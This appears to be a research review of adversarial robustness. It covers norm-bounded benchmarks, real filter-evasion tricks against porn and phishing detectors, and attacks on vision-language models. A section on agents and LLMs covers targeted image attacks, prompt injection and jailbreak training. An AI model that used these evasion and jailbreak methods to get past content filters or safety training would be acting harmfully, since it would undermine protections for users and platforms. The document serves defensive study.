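| Must start from a given input and change it undetectably | No convincing case found |
| Must start from a given input and preserve its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
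| May submit anything that looks genuine | A banned person disguising their face to get past cameras and guards |
| May submit anything that carries a certain payload | Spam, malware |
| May submit anything | A thief unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Norm tests most closely match the first row, because the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would face that constraint and found no compelling example. A subtle change can delay discovery of an attack or make the attack easier to deny, but an attacker who fails with a subtle change can try a stronger one or start from another image. The people watching the pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side and will put up with a badly cropped picture.

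Attackers also have easier alternatives to the attacks that researchers often cite as motivation. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can coat the licence plate with a spray that overexposes photographs.

The simplest alternative to perturbing an image is to submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make this easier because it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. An attacker would need about 16 tries on average against RobustBench's leading ℓ∞ defence for CIFAR-10, compared with 19 against an undefended WideResNet-28-10.

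Gilmer and colleagues also attacked Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit classifier, which nobody had yet broken within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They left each digit and its immediate surroundings unchanged but altered the rest of the background without limit, which fooled the classifier on every digit. Drawing random lines across the image also fooled it, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the model.

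Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with part of the argument. He argued that accuracy on ordinary test images is a poor measure of the errors that gradient attacks produce, which are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. He thought the right balance between clean and robust accuracy depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison, a defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers using the tested ℓ∞ attack were present at least 7.1% of the time.

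### Altered pictures on social media

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, searched about 4 million images for pornographic advertisements altered to get past automatic filters. They collected the images from two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, between March and August 2018. Their program kept images that contained text or a QR code, since an advertisement needs to include contact details. It then checked each person in an image separately for explicit content, because advertisers can't hide everything without losing their audience. Finally, it ran the remaining images through four existing filters and reported those that at least one filter missed.

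The program found 4,353 such images. The table shows how advertisers had altered them. The shares add up to more than 100% because many images combined several changes.

| Change | Share of images | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% | dense |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% | local |
| Rotation | 24.9% | dense |
| Blur | 19.0% | dense, strongest at edges |
| Colour change | 3.7% | dense |
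| Added texture, such as brick | 3.0% | dense |
| Transparency and overlap with another image | 1.0% | dense |

More than a third of the images (35.6%) got past all four filters, which included Google's and Yahoo's.

Yuan and colleagues then applied five of these changes, at four settings each, to 250 unaltered pornographic images and tested the Google and Yahoo filters. Even the weakest noise, with a variance of 0.083 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, was effective. That variance means a typical change of about 73/255 per coordinate before clipping, or 18 times the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ budget. The mildest blur replaced each pixel with the average of a 3×3 square. This hardly affects flat areas, but beside a sharp edge between black and white it changes pixels by 85/255.

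The size of a change was a poor predictor of whether it evaded the filters. Rotating an image by 45 degrees made it much harder to detect, while rotating it by 90 or 180 degrees made little difference, even though all three rotations have huge norms. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the filters' training data included right-angle rotations but not others.

They also searched their collection for faint perturbations that evaded all four filters, and found none. To test their search program, they made 200 examples with a gradient attack on Yahoo's filter, and the program caught 196. Advertisers seem to have used ready-made effects instead. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of 1,325 images were altered versions of one picture.

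These platforms are strict about removing explicit content, so advertisers have a strong reason to disguise it. Altered advertisements made up about 0.1% of the Chinese images, but a smaller search of Twitter found only six among 80,000 images.

### A benchmark built from moderation practice

In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) built a test from 22 alterations similar to those they had seen people use against Google's image filters. They give no counts of real cases, so the benchmark shows what kinds of changes attackers make but not how common each kind is.

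| Group | Examples | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | Inverting the colours of alternate strips, redrawing the image as dots | dense |
| Transformations | Rotating or swirling the image, shifting strips sideways | dense |
| Compositions | Shrinking the image and placing it inside another photograph | dense |
| Overlays | Repeated text or icons, a semi-transparent photograph | spread over the whole image, sometimes with gaps |
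| Machine-learning methods | Imitating a painting's style, adding adversarial patches to the corners | dense |

None of the 22 alterations is confined to one small region or a few scattered pixels. Even adding a patch changes pixels throughout the image, because the method shrinks the original to make room for it.

Inverting alternate strips of an image changes it far more than a norm budget allows. If the brightness values in a 224×224 RGB image are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the inversion changes half the coordinates by 0.5 on average. The total change is roughly 37,600, compared with the usual ℓ1 budget of 40 for ImageNet.

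Stimberg and colleagues set the strength of each alteration by searching for the settings that most reduced one network's accuracy. They weakened any alteration that left more than two of 50 sample images unrecognisable to people. Models sorted the images into 16 broad classes, such as dog or boat. An image counts towards the main score only if the model classifies it correctly under all three of the alterations reserved for testing. The best of 38 existing models scored about 62%.

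Training a ResNet-50 on ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255 lowered its accuracy on these three alterations. Part of the drop may reflect the lower clean accuracy that such training usually brings, and the result covers one architecture and a short, two-step attack. Networks trained on the other 19 alterations became very accurate on those, but the improvement carried over only partly to the three new ones, and the training gave no protection against norm-bounded attacks.

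Commercial filters still had this weakness in 2026. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tested three image-moderation services with seven simple transformations that require no knowledge of the model. Transformations of low or moderate strength changed many decisions by OpenAI's service, which the paper examined most closely. These were researchers' tests, so they show what would work against such services but not what attackers currently do.

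### Phishing pages and their logos

A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords. Some detectors compare the page or its logo with stored images of well-known brands and flag it if it looks like a brand's page but has the wrong web address.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, published 100 phishing pages that had evaded a security company's detector, as part of three case studies with companies. The detector had missed more than 9,000 pages in one month, according to Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*. Phishers had evaded detectors by stretching logos or restyling company names. Such changes are local on the full page, but they can cover most of the input to a detector that first extracts the logo.

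Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, used a much larger sample of 451,514 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023. They ran detectors on these pages and examined 1,000 misses from each of six by hand. For the four that rely on logos, the share of misses with each feature was:

- a recoloured logo: 4.5–5.8%
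- no logo: 3.7–8.8%
- a logo merged with another: 4.8–11.7%
- text added to the image: 1.3–15.3%
- an outdated logo, which may not be deliberate evasion: 0.8–19.4%

In another 24% to 65% of misses, the logo looked like the real one. Any faint perturbations that phishers use would be in this group. Ji and colleagues see possible signs of them, because many of these logos scored just below the detector's threshold. But a slightly different version of a logo could produce the same near miss. The paper's measure of image quality can't separate the two explanations either, because its cut-off of 4 decibels permits a typical change of 0.63 per coordinate, while a change of 8/255 everywhere would score 30 decibels.

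Many of the misses also had a simpler cause. The detector PhishIntention located a normal-looking logo in 377 of its 1,000 misses, but only 28 of those remained after Ji and colleagues set aside pages that had failed the detector's other checks, such as whether the page asks for a password.

In a separate experiment, they altered the logos on 110 brands' pages and paired the pages with fake web addresses. The table shows how often two detectors raised an alarm.

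| Change to the logo | PhishIntention | Phishpedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 67.7% |
| Removed | 0.8% | 11.4% |
| Recoloured | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| Blurred | 9.2% | 32.2% |
| Capital letters swapped for small ones, or the reverse | 11.1% | 35.6% |
| Projected gradient descent | 20.0% | 58.3% |

Recolouring a logo hurt the detectors' performance far more than the gradient attack did. The comparison probably understates how effective gradient attacks can be, since the experiment seems to have used the same perturbed logos for every detector instead of attacking each one directly. Still, it shows that a phisher with ordinary image-editing software has little reason to use a gradient attack.

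### Files and network traffic

An attacker who alters malware has to keep it working, so a norm budget describes the attacker's options poorly. Suppose a detector records whether a file contains each of five items, and the malware needs two of them to run. The attacker can add or remove the other three in any combination, which gives eight working files, including the original. An ℓ0 budget of 2 allows changes to at most two of the five items, which gives 16 files. Nine of these lack an item that the malware needs, and the budget excludes the working file in which all three of the other items change.

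Real malware authors have even more freedom. Gilmer and colleagues point out that these attackers already encrypt the harmful part of a program and randomise the code that decrypts it. This can alter most of the file's bytes without changing what the program does.

Network traffic has a different constraint, because its features depend on one another. An intruder who sends more packets of the same size also raises the total number of bytes, so a perturbation that changes only one of these figures describes traffic that can't exist. Outsiders normally can't see a detector's gradients or send it queries, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the dependencies between features make gradient attacks on intrusion detectors even less practical.

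Norm-style training can help even when its perturbations are unrealistic. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) trained detectors of malicious PDF files against attacks that change the detector's features directly, with a limit or penalty on the size of the change. It then tested them against attacks that alter real malware. The training worked for detectors that examine a file's content, but had limited effect on those that examine its structure.

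Both kinds of detector improved significantly when their training also took account of "conserved" features, which an attacker can't change without breaking the malware. These detectors resisted various real attacks, whereas training against one real attack generalised less well. An imperfect model of the attacker that includes the main constraint may therefore be more useful than an exact copy of one attack.

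### The attacks that nobody recorded

Researchers can study only the attacks that someone caught, which can distort their samples. The phishing detector that Draganovic and colleagues describe gives each web page a confidence score, blocks pages with high scores and passes those with low ones. Staff review only the pages in between, and the hundreds of pages that the company supplied for the study came from this middle group. A successful gradient attack could lower a page's score enough to avoid review, which would keep the page out of the sample.

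Ji and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from an industry list that included reported phishing addresses regardless of how a detector would score them. But the list covered only pages that someone had reported, and the researchers' crawler could open only 6.1 million of the 15.7 million addresses.

The records could also contain faint perturbations that nobody recognised. A user can report a pornographic picture or a fake login page for its content without noticing any perturbation. The person who handles the report may then assume the filter made an ordinary error.

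Attackers may still optimise, despite the lack of evidence for gradient attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, tests them and keeps the best. The sparse attacks on image classifiers showed that this kind of random search can find small perturbations as well as large ones.

A platform could look for hidden cases by sampling accepted uploads at random and comparing any prohibited images it finds with other copies of the same picture. Such copies may be easy to find, since 3,981 of the 4,353 images in Yuan and colleagues' collection shared explicit content with at least one other.

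## What do norm tests tell us about language and vision-language models?

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, receive those images as pixels, so the ℓ∞ tests for classifiers work on them with few changes. Defended models now score far higher on these tests than they did in 2024. But models with good ℓ∞ scores have not been similarly robust to patches or to misleading words written in the image. Text is harder to test this way because a word can't change by a tiny amount.

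### Scoring a model that writes sentences

Many vision-language models combine two networks. An image encoder, often CLIP's, turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a language model takes those numbers and the user's question as input and generates an answer. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo are open models of this kind.

The attacker's problem keeps its old form, with a new loss. For an image x, a question q and a correct answer made of the words y₁, y₂ and so on, the attack maximises:

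L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | earlier words of the answer, x + δ, q), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

An answer can be partly right, so testers need a graded score. For captions, they use CIDEr, which measures how closely the wording matches captions that people wrote. Good models score above 100 on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. For questions with short answers, testers report accuracy. A targeted attack succeeds only if the output contains the attacker's exact sentence.

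### Robust image encoders

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, defended the encoder and left the language model alone. Their method, FARE, trains a new encoder φ to give nearly the same output on an attacked image as the original encoder gave on the clean one:

min over φ of the average, over images, of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ_original(x)‖₂² ]

The training needs no labels. The new encoder produces almost the same output as the original on clean images, so a developer can swap it into an existing model without retraining the rest. Two passes through ImageNet were enough, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP.

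Attacks of size 4/255 lowered LLaVA's COCO score from 115.5 to 3.1 with the original encoder, and from 102.4 to 40.9 with a FARE encoder trained at the same perturbation size. Targeted attacks of that size succeeded on every image with the original encoder and on none with FARE. The targeted attacks ran for 10,000 steps, and Schlarmann and colleagues warn that 500 steps would have made the model with the original encoder look much safer.

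Later refinements of this kind of fine-tuning have brought small gains. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) improves on FARE at 8/255 by 1.8 points in captioning and 1.4 in question answering. Adversarial training from the start of CLIP's own training has brought much larger gains. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) did this, then also trained LLaVA on attacked images, and scored 81.3 on COCO at 8/255, compared with 30.4 for FARE. Its encoder was also larger, used higher-resolution images and was trained at budgets of up to 8/255, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of early training alone.

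*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports a better-matched comparison. All the encoders in the table are the same size except the ViT-B/16, which is smaller. The strong attack uses several correct answers as its targets, then runs again at higher numerical precision on the images where it failed. Caption scores are averages over two datasets, and question scores over four.

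| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, 8/255, single attack | Captions, 8/255, strong attack | Questions, clean | Questions, 8/255, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16, ℓ∞-trained on ImageNet | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| CLIP-style, ℓ∞-trained on web images and captions | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
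| The same, with ℓ∞ training of the language model too | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

FARE looks three times as robust in captioning under the single attack as under the strong one, so these models have the same evaluation problem as classifiers. A larger CLIP-style encoder averaged about 44 in captioning under the strong attack, even without the extra language-model training.

The ViT-B/16 is the kind of robust ImageNet classifier that leaderboards rank, but it works poorly as an encoder for LLaVA. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it was trained on images without captions. Its smaller size and much smaller training set may also contribute.

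Adversarial training of the language model helps only if the encoder is already robust. With the undefended encoder, this training lowered the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores under the strong attack were zero. *Double Visual Defense* reports a similar collapse.

Adding random noise to each image before the model processes it is a defence that takes less compute. It raised the undefended model's scores to about the level of the robust ones, even when the attack averaged over noisy copies of the image. But it didn't help against attackers with full knowledge of the defence, so these scores are weaker evidence of robustness than those in the table.

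### Changes outside the ℓ∞ budget

ℓ∞ training of these encoders carries over to ℓ2 attacks to varying degrees. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) used encoders to decide which of two pictures is more like a third, and attacked the third. One FARE encoder, trained at 4/255, was right 90.6% of the time on clean images, 74.3% under ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255 and 66.1% under ℓ2 attacks of 3. The undefended version scored zero under both. On a second collection, the same FARE encoder fell to 19.0% under ℓ∞ attacks and 6.0% under ℓ2 attacks.

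Patches did far more damage. Huang and colleagues tested their universal perturbations on a FARE encoder and a TeCoA encoder, both trained at 2/255. TeCoA is an earlier method that trains the encoder to match attacked ImageNet photographs with the right class names. The table shows average attack success over eight image collections.

| Universal perturbation | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, up to 12/255 | 13.4% | 6.6% |
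| ℓ2, size penalised | 58.3% | 27.0% |
| Patch, size penalised | 96.2% | 95.8% |

The ℓ∞ perturbation was six times the training budget and still mostly failed, although an attack aimed directly at these encoders would do better. The ℓ2 and patch rows are harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues penalised the size of those perturbations without setting a limit, so the three attacks are not matched in strength. Still, an ℓ∞ test would not have revealed the patch result.

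The evidence on sparse changes comes mainly from undefended models. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (Botocan, Meier and Dolamic, 2024) compared changes to scattered pixels with changes to rows, diagonals and small blocks. Changing a block of 16 pixels, about 0.02% of the image, fooled ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, 99% of the time. Scattered changes worked best on the other three multimodal models and on two ordinary classifiers.

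The ordinary classifiers were harder to fool, but they were also more accurate on clean images. A ResNet-50 classified 81% of them correctly, compared with 54% for ALIGN, so ALIGN's correct answers may have had smaller margins. *XSPA* (2026) found that sparse changes also disrupt captioning and question answering. Neither study shows how much ℓ∞ training would help.

### Words written in the picture

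CLIP learns from captions, so it also responds to text in images. A label that reads "dog" on a picture of a cat can make it classify the picture as a dog, which researchers call a typographic attack. The label is a kind of patch that anyone can make with a pen.

In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested six FARE and TeCoA encoders on 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading labels attached. The encoders averaged 31.6% accuracy, less than ordinary CLIP models did. Jia and colleagues conclude that robust training can make models more vulnerable to such labels.

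The labels may not explain all of the drop. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult but unaltered photographs, *Double Visual Defense* measured 70.8% accuracy for an ordinary CLIP encoder and 23.7% for FARE, although the two were within five points of each other on ImageNet. Fine-tuning on ImageNet seems to have greatly reduced FARE's ability to recognize unfamiliar pictures. Photographing each object with and without its label would separate this effect from the effect of the labels.

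Researchers have mostly built separate defences for this attack. *Dyslexify* (2025) finds the parts of CLIP that respond to writing and suppresses them. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, 2026) also changes the model's internal processing without retraining it.

Norm-bounded attacks and attacks that put misleading text in an image may overlap. *Double Visual Defense* attacked its own robust models with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 16/255 to make them write a particular sentence, and fragments of that sentence appeared as lettering in the perturbation. The models had become hard to fool with meaningless patterns, which seems to be why the attack produced writing. The paper suggests training on misleading text as a next step.

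### Robots and agents

Vision-language-action models control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) placed patches in the camera's view in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. The patches substantially increased the failure rate of leading models, and their defence reduced this effect. *RECLAIM* (2026) is another patch defence, and *CertVLA* (2026) offers certificates against physical visual attacks. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) concerns effects that persist in these models after the patch is gone.

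This research is about patches, and it doesn't establish whether an ℓ∞ score predicts how well a robot will perform when a patch is in view. Even a patch score for single images would be hard to convert into a failure rate for whole tasks. Suppose a task takes 50 decisions, any error ruins it, and each decision has an independent 2% chance of error. The robot then succeeds about 36% of the time. A robot that can correct its mistakes would do better, but a patch that stays in view may cause the same mistake repeatedly.

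The closest ℓ∞ evidence on agents that read a screen and act on it comes from the targeted attacks on LLaVA. One of the target sentences was a command to send an email. LLaVA had no email account, so the attacks tested only whether it would write the command. At 4/255, it did so for all 25 images with the original encoder and for none with FARE. *Double Visual Defense* tested ten images at 16/255. FARE failed on two of them, and the paper's best model failed on none.

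An attacker who controls part of a web page can write the instruction there in plain words, which is easier than perturbing an image. This is called prompt injection.

A robust image encoder also doesn't defend against harmful requests in the user's text. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests, each with an image. With unaltered images, LLaVA complied with 12 requests using the original encoder and 13 using the robust encoder, FARE. With images perturbed by up to 16/255, the counts were 24 and 15. FARE prevented most of the increase caused by the perturbations, but it could not prevent compliance with the 13 requests that had worked without them.

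### What counts as a small change to text?

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The simplest measure of a change is the number of tokens or characters that differ, much like the ℓ0 count for pixels. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker can replace one token of a 20-token prompt in about 640,000 ways, and two in about 195 billion. The gradient is of limited use for choosing replacements, because the attacker can't move from one token to another in small steps.

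The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. A paraphrase can replace every token and keep essentially the same meaning, which adding the single token "not" would reverse. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) trained robust versions of CLIP's text encoder but left out token-level attacks because they often change a sentence's meaning.

### Training inside an embedding ball

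The alternative is to measure changes inside the model, which turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so an attack can follow the gradient within a norm limit, just as it does with pixels. Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this to train models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. Their method has the form:

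min over θ of [ average over harmful requests of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, e + δ, safe answer) ] + [ ordinary loss on useful tasks ]

Here e is the request's list of embeddings. The second part stops the model from learning to refuse everything. Finding an embedding attack takes orders of magnitude less computation than searching over tokens, which makes the training practical.

The perturbed embeddings usually match no token, so nobody could type them. More seriously, the budget can exclude every token an attacker could substitute. If a token's nearest neighbour is at a distance of 1 and the budget is 0.1, the ball around that token contains no other token. Even a perfect guarantee inside the ball then wouldn't cover any substitutions, or attacks that add text to the prompt. Any protection against real prompts has to come from the model generalising beyond the perturbations it was trained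 on.

Xhonneux and Günnemann found that robustness to embedding attacks can carry over to attacks on tokens. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation based on a linear transformer, in which a bound on the error under input attacks falls as the training radius grows. Real language models aren't linear, so this gives a reason to expect some carry-over but doesn't predict how much.

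*MixAT* (2025) found that the carry-over is incomplete. Models trained on a mixture of embedding and token attacks were significantly more robust across kinds of attack than models trained on embedding attacks alone, and their training took a similar amount of compute. Li and colleagues had found the same pattern in person detectors, where training on patches and faint changes together worked better than training on patches alone.

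Length can also serve as a budget. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier result that training on adversarial endings of one length can defend against endings whose length is proportional to the square of the training length. If the constant of proportionality were 1, training on 20-token endings would defend against 400-token endings. Norm tests on images rarely provide this kind of relation between budgets, though this one applies only to attacks that use adversarial endings.

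### Is there still a clear test of success?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that research on language models lacks the exact definition of a successful attack that made robustness measurable in norm-bounded classification. "Harmful" output has no exact definition, and researchers usually ask another language model to judge it. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can get a near-perfect score without being safe.

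There is also no natural bound on the attacks. A model should never give instructions for a bomb, whatever the prompt, so an attacker can use any prompt. Searching for attacks is also harder. Rando and colleagues point out that people were still finding stronger attacks than automated methods did, so a failed automated attack is weak evidence of safety. They add that a decade of work on the easier ℓp problem hasn't solved it.

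The contrast is slightly overstated. A perturbation within a large norm budget sometimes changes the label people give the input, and an answer that the test counts as wrong may then be right. But at small budgets the old test is far clearer than a judgement of harm, so most of the argument stands.

One reply that Rando and colleagues discuss is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but they argue that rare successful attacks matter more as models become more capable, and they see little progress in preventing them. Another reply is that refusing a forbidden topic should be easier than classifying every image correctly, because the right behaviour doesn't depend on context. However, an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts.

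The best reply is that testers can choose narrower questions. A program can check whether an agent sent an email without permission, and Rando and colleagues agree that success is often measurable for prompt injections. Testers could also cap the length of the attacker's text. The cap would be as artificial as the 8/255 limit, but it would let researchers compare defences on the same set of attacks. Rando and colleagues recommend well-defined sub-problems like these for scientific understanding, but accept looser demonstrations when the aim is to expose a real danger.

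Even with an exact criterion for attack success, a norm test can rank the less useful model higher. In the targeted attacks at 16/255 in *Double Visual Defense*, LLaVA wrote the attacker's sentence 65.0% of the time with FARE and 26.7% with TeCoA. But TeCoA's captions were already worse at 4/255, where neither model ever wrote the sentence. *Double Visual Defense* suggests that LLaVA with TeCoA tends to answer without regard to the picture. A model that ignores its input is hard to attack through that input, so attack success rates need to be read alongside a measure of usefulness.

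## Do broader tests catch what a single norm misses?

Researchers have widened the standard test in three ways. Some count an image only if the model still classifies it correctly under attacks in several norms, some use distortions the model never trained on, and some combine many attacks at many strengths in a leaderboard. All three approaches reveal large weaknesses in ℓ∞-trained models that an ℓ∞ test misses. But the scores depend heavily on how the test combines its attacks, and these tests usually leave out patches and ℓ0 budgets.

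### The worst case over several norms

Scionis and colleagues ranked models separately in four norms. Union accuracy, a stricter score, is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack. It can't exceed the model's lowest accuracy in any single norm, but it can be much lower. If a model keeps 60% accuracy in each of two norms, its union accuracy can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how often the two attacks succeed on the same images.

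For ℓ∞-trained models, ℓ1 attacks account for almost all the accuracy lost when ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks are combined. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, tested an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network that kept 50.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, 57.3% under ℓ2 and 16.0% under ℓ1. Its union accuracy, which counts only images classified correctly under all three types of attack, was 15.6%, so adding the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks to the ℓ1 attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points.

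Across ten RobustBench models, *Auto-ART* (2026) found that accuracy averaged over several norms was 12.3 points lower than ℓ∞ accuracy, and accuracy in the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. These gaps depend on the budgets chosen for the other norms, since budgets in different norms have no common scale.

Papers also differ in how they define the union score. *Generalist++* (2025) uses the average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy. A model with 50% accuracy in one norm and 70% in the other would score 60%, although it can classify at most 50% of images correctly under both attacks.

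### Distortions the model never trained on

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reserved six attacks for testing: ℓ1 perturbations, elastic warping, changes to an image's JPEG code, fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. Most of these attacks adjust an effect's settings instead of changing pixels directly. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness and direction of the snowflakes.

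The score for each attack is the sum of the model's accuracies at six strengths, divided by the same sum for networks trained on that attack. The overall score is the average over the six attacks, multiplied by 100. The table shows the results for ℓ∞-trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, along with an ℓ∞ score calculated the same way.

| ℓ∞ training budget | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Score on the six reserved attacks |
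|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate ℓ∞ training helped against unfamiliar attacks, but raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 lowered the score on those attacks by almost five points while improving the ℓ∞ score by 17. ℓ2 training did better on the unfamiliar attacks, with a best score of 50.7.

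In a 2023 revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to 19 attacks. The main score is the average accuracy under eight of them. People still labeled 91.2% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 95.4% of clean ones. On ImageNet, an undefended ResNet-50 scored 1.6%, an ℓ∞-trained version 10.0% and an ℓ2-trained version 13.9%.

Accuracy varies widely between attacks, which the average doesn't show. An ℓ∞-trained transformer had 52.6% accuracy under the JPEG attack but only 8.1% under one that overlays coloured polygons.

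DINOv2, a large model without adversarial training, scored highest, at 27.7%. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that a model can resist unfamiliar attacks without resisting norm-bounded ones, but the searches behind this score may have been too weak. Under projected gradient descent, DINOv2's ℓ∞ accuracy fell only from 16.7% at a budget of 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255, which suggests that the search was failing. The first two attacks in AutoAttack cut it to 0.0% at every budget. The eight distortions also rely on projected gradient descent, so a better search might lower the scores on them too.

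### MultiRobustBench

The broadest of these tests is *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a leaderboard for CIFAR-10 models. It uses nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths: ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, two kinds of warping, colour shifts, two JPEG attacks, and changes within an LPIPS distance.

For each attack and strength, the test divides the model's accuracy by that of a ResNet-18 trained on exactly that attack, then multiplies by 100. One ranking uses the average of these scores and the other uses the lowest. Suppose a model's accuracy is 20% on one attack and 60% on another, while the ResNet-18s trained on those attacks reach 40% and 80%. The model's scores are 50 and 75, so its average score is 62.5 and its worst-case score is 50.

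Dai and colleagues tested 16 models. A network trained on three norms with extra data had the best average score, 67.76. A network trained only on ℓ2 perturbations, with a million synthetic images, came second at 65.44. Without extra data, the three-norm network scored 63.54, so data seem to matter about as much as the number of norms. The best ℓ∞-trained model ranked seventh overall but did best against elastic warping.

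No model had a worst-case score above 3.30. A classifier that labels every image "frog" would be right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images under any attack, so its worst-case score would be at least 10. The worst-case ranking is therefore a poor guide to choosing a defence. It also includes very strong attacks, such as ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1, about three times the usual budget of 8/255. A defence trained at the usual budget will probably fail against these attacks, while the specialist it is compared with was trained at that strength.

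### Training on several norms at once

Li and colleagues combined patches with faint ℓ∞ changes to train person detectors, but most work on classifiers combines norms. The two simplest methods come from *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019). Both methods attack every training image separately in each norm. The averaging method trains on all the resulting images, while the worst-case method trains only on the version of each image with the highest loss.

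Each of those attacks searches only its own allowed set. Maini and colleagues instead built a single attack, multi steepest descent (MSD), that can switch between norms as it runs:

1. Compute the gradient at the current perturbation.
2. Take the best step for each norm separately, and bring each result back within that norm's budget.
3. Measure the loss for the three candidates and keep the one with the highest.
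4. Repeat from the new perturbation.

One step may therefore change the whole image slightly, and the next may change a few coordinates a lot. The final perturbation always fits within at least one of the budgets.

The table shows Maini and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, using a PreActResNet-18 and budgets of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
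| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Worst case | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with ℓ∞ training, MSD tripled union accuracy and lowered accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points. The ℓ1 and union figures are probably too high, because these tests predate ℓ1-APGD, a stronger attack. Croce and Hein later measured 6.3% ℓ1 accuracy for an ℓ∞-trained network with the same architecture.

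Newer methods have brought modest gains. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks and routes each image according to its content. On CIFAR-100, its union accuracy was 18.23%, compared with 15.21% for MSD, and its accuracy under ℓ1 attacks was 28.40%. On 100 ImageNet classes, its union accuracy was 39.65%, compared with 35.84% for MSD, and its clean accuracy was 73.58%. It also had the highest accuracy under attacks in each of the three norms.

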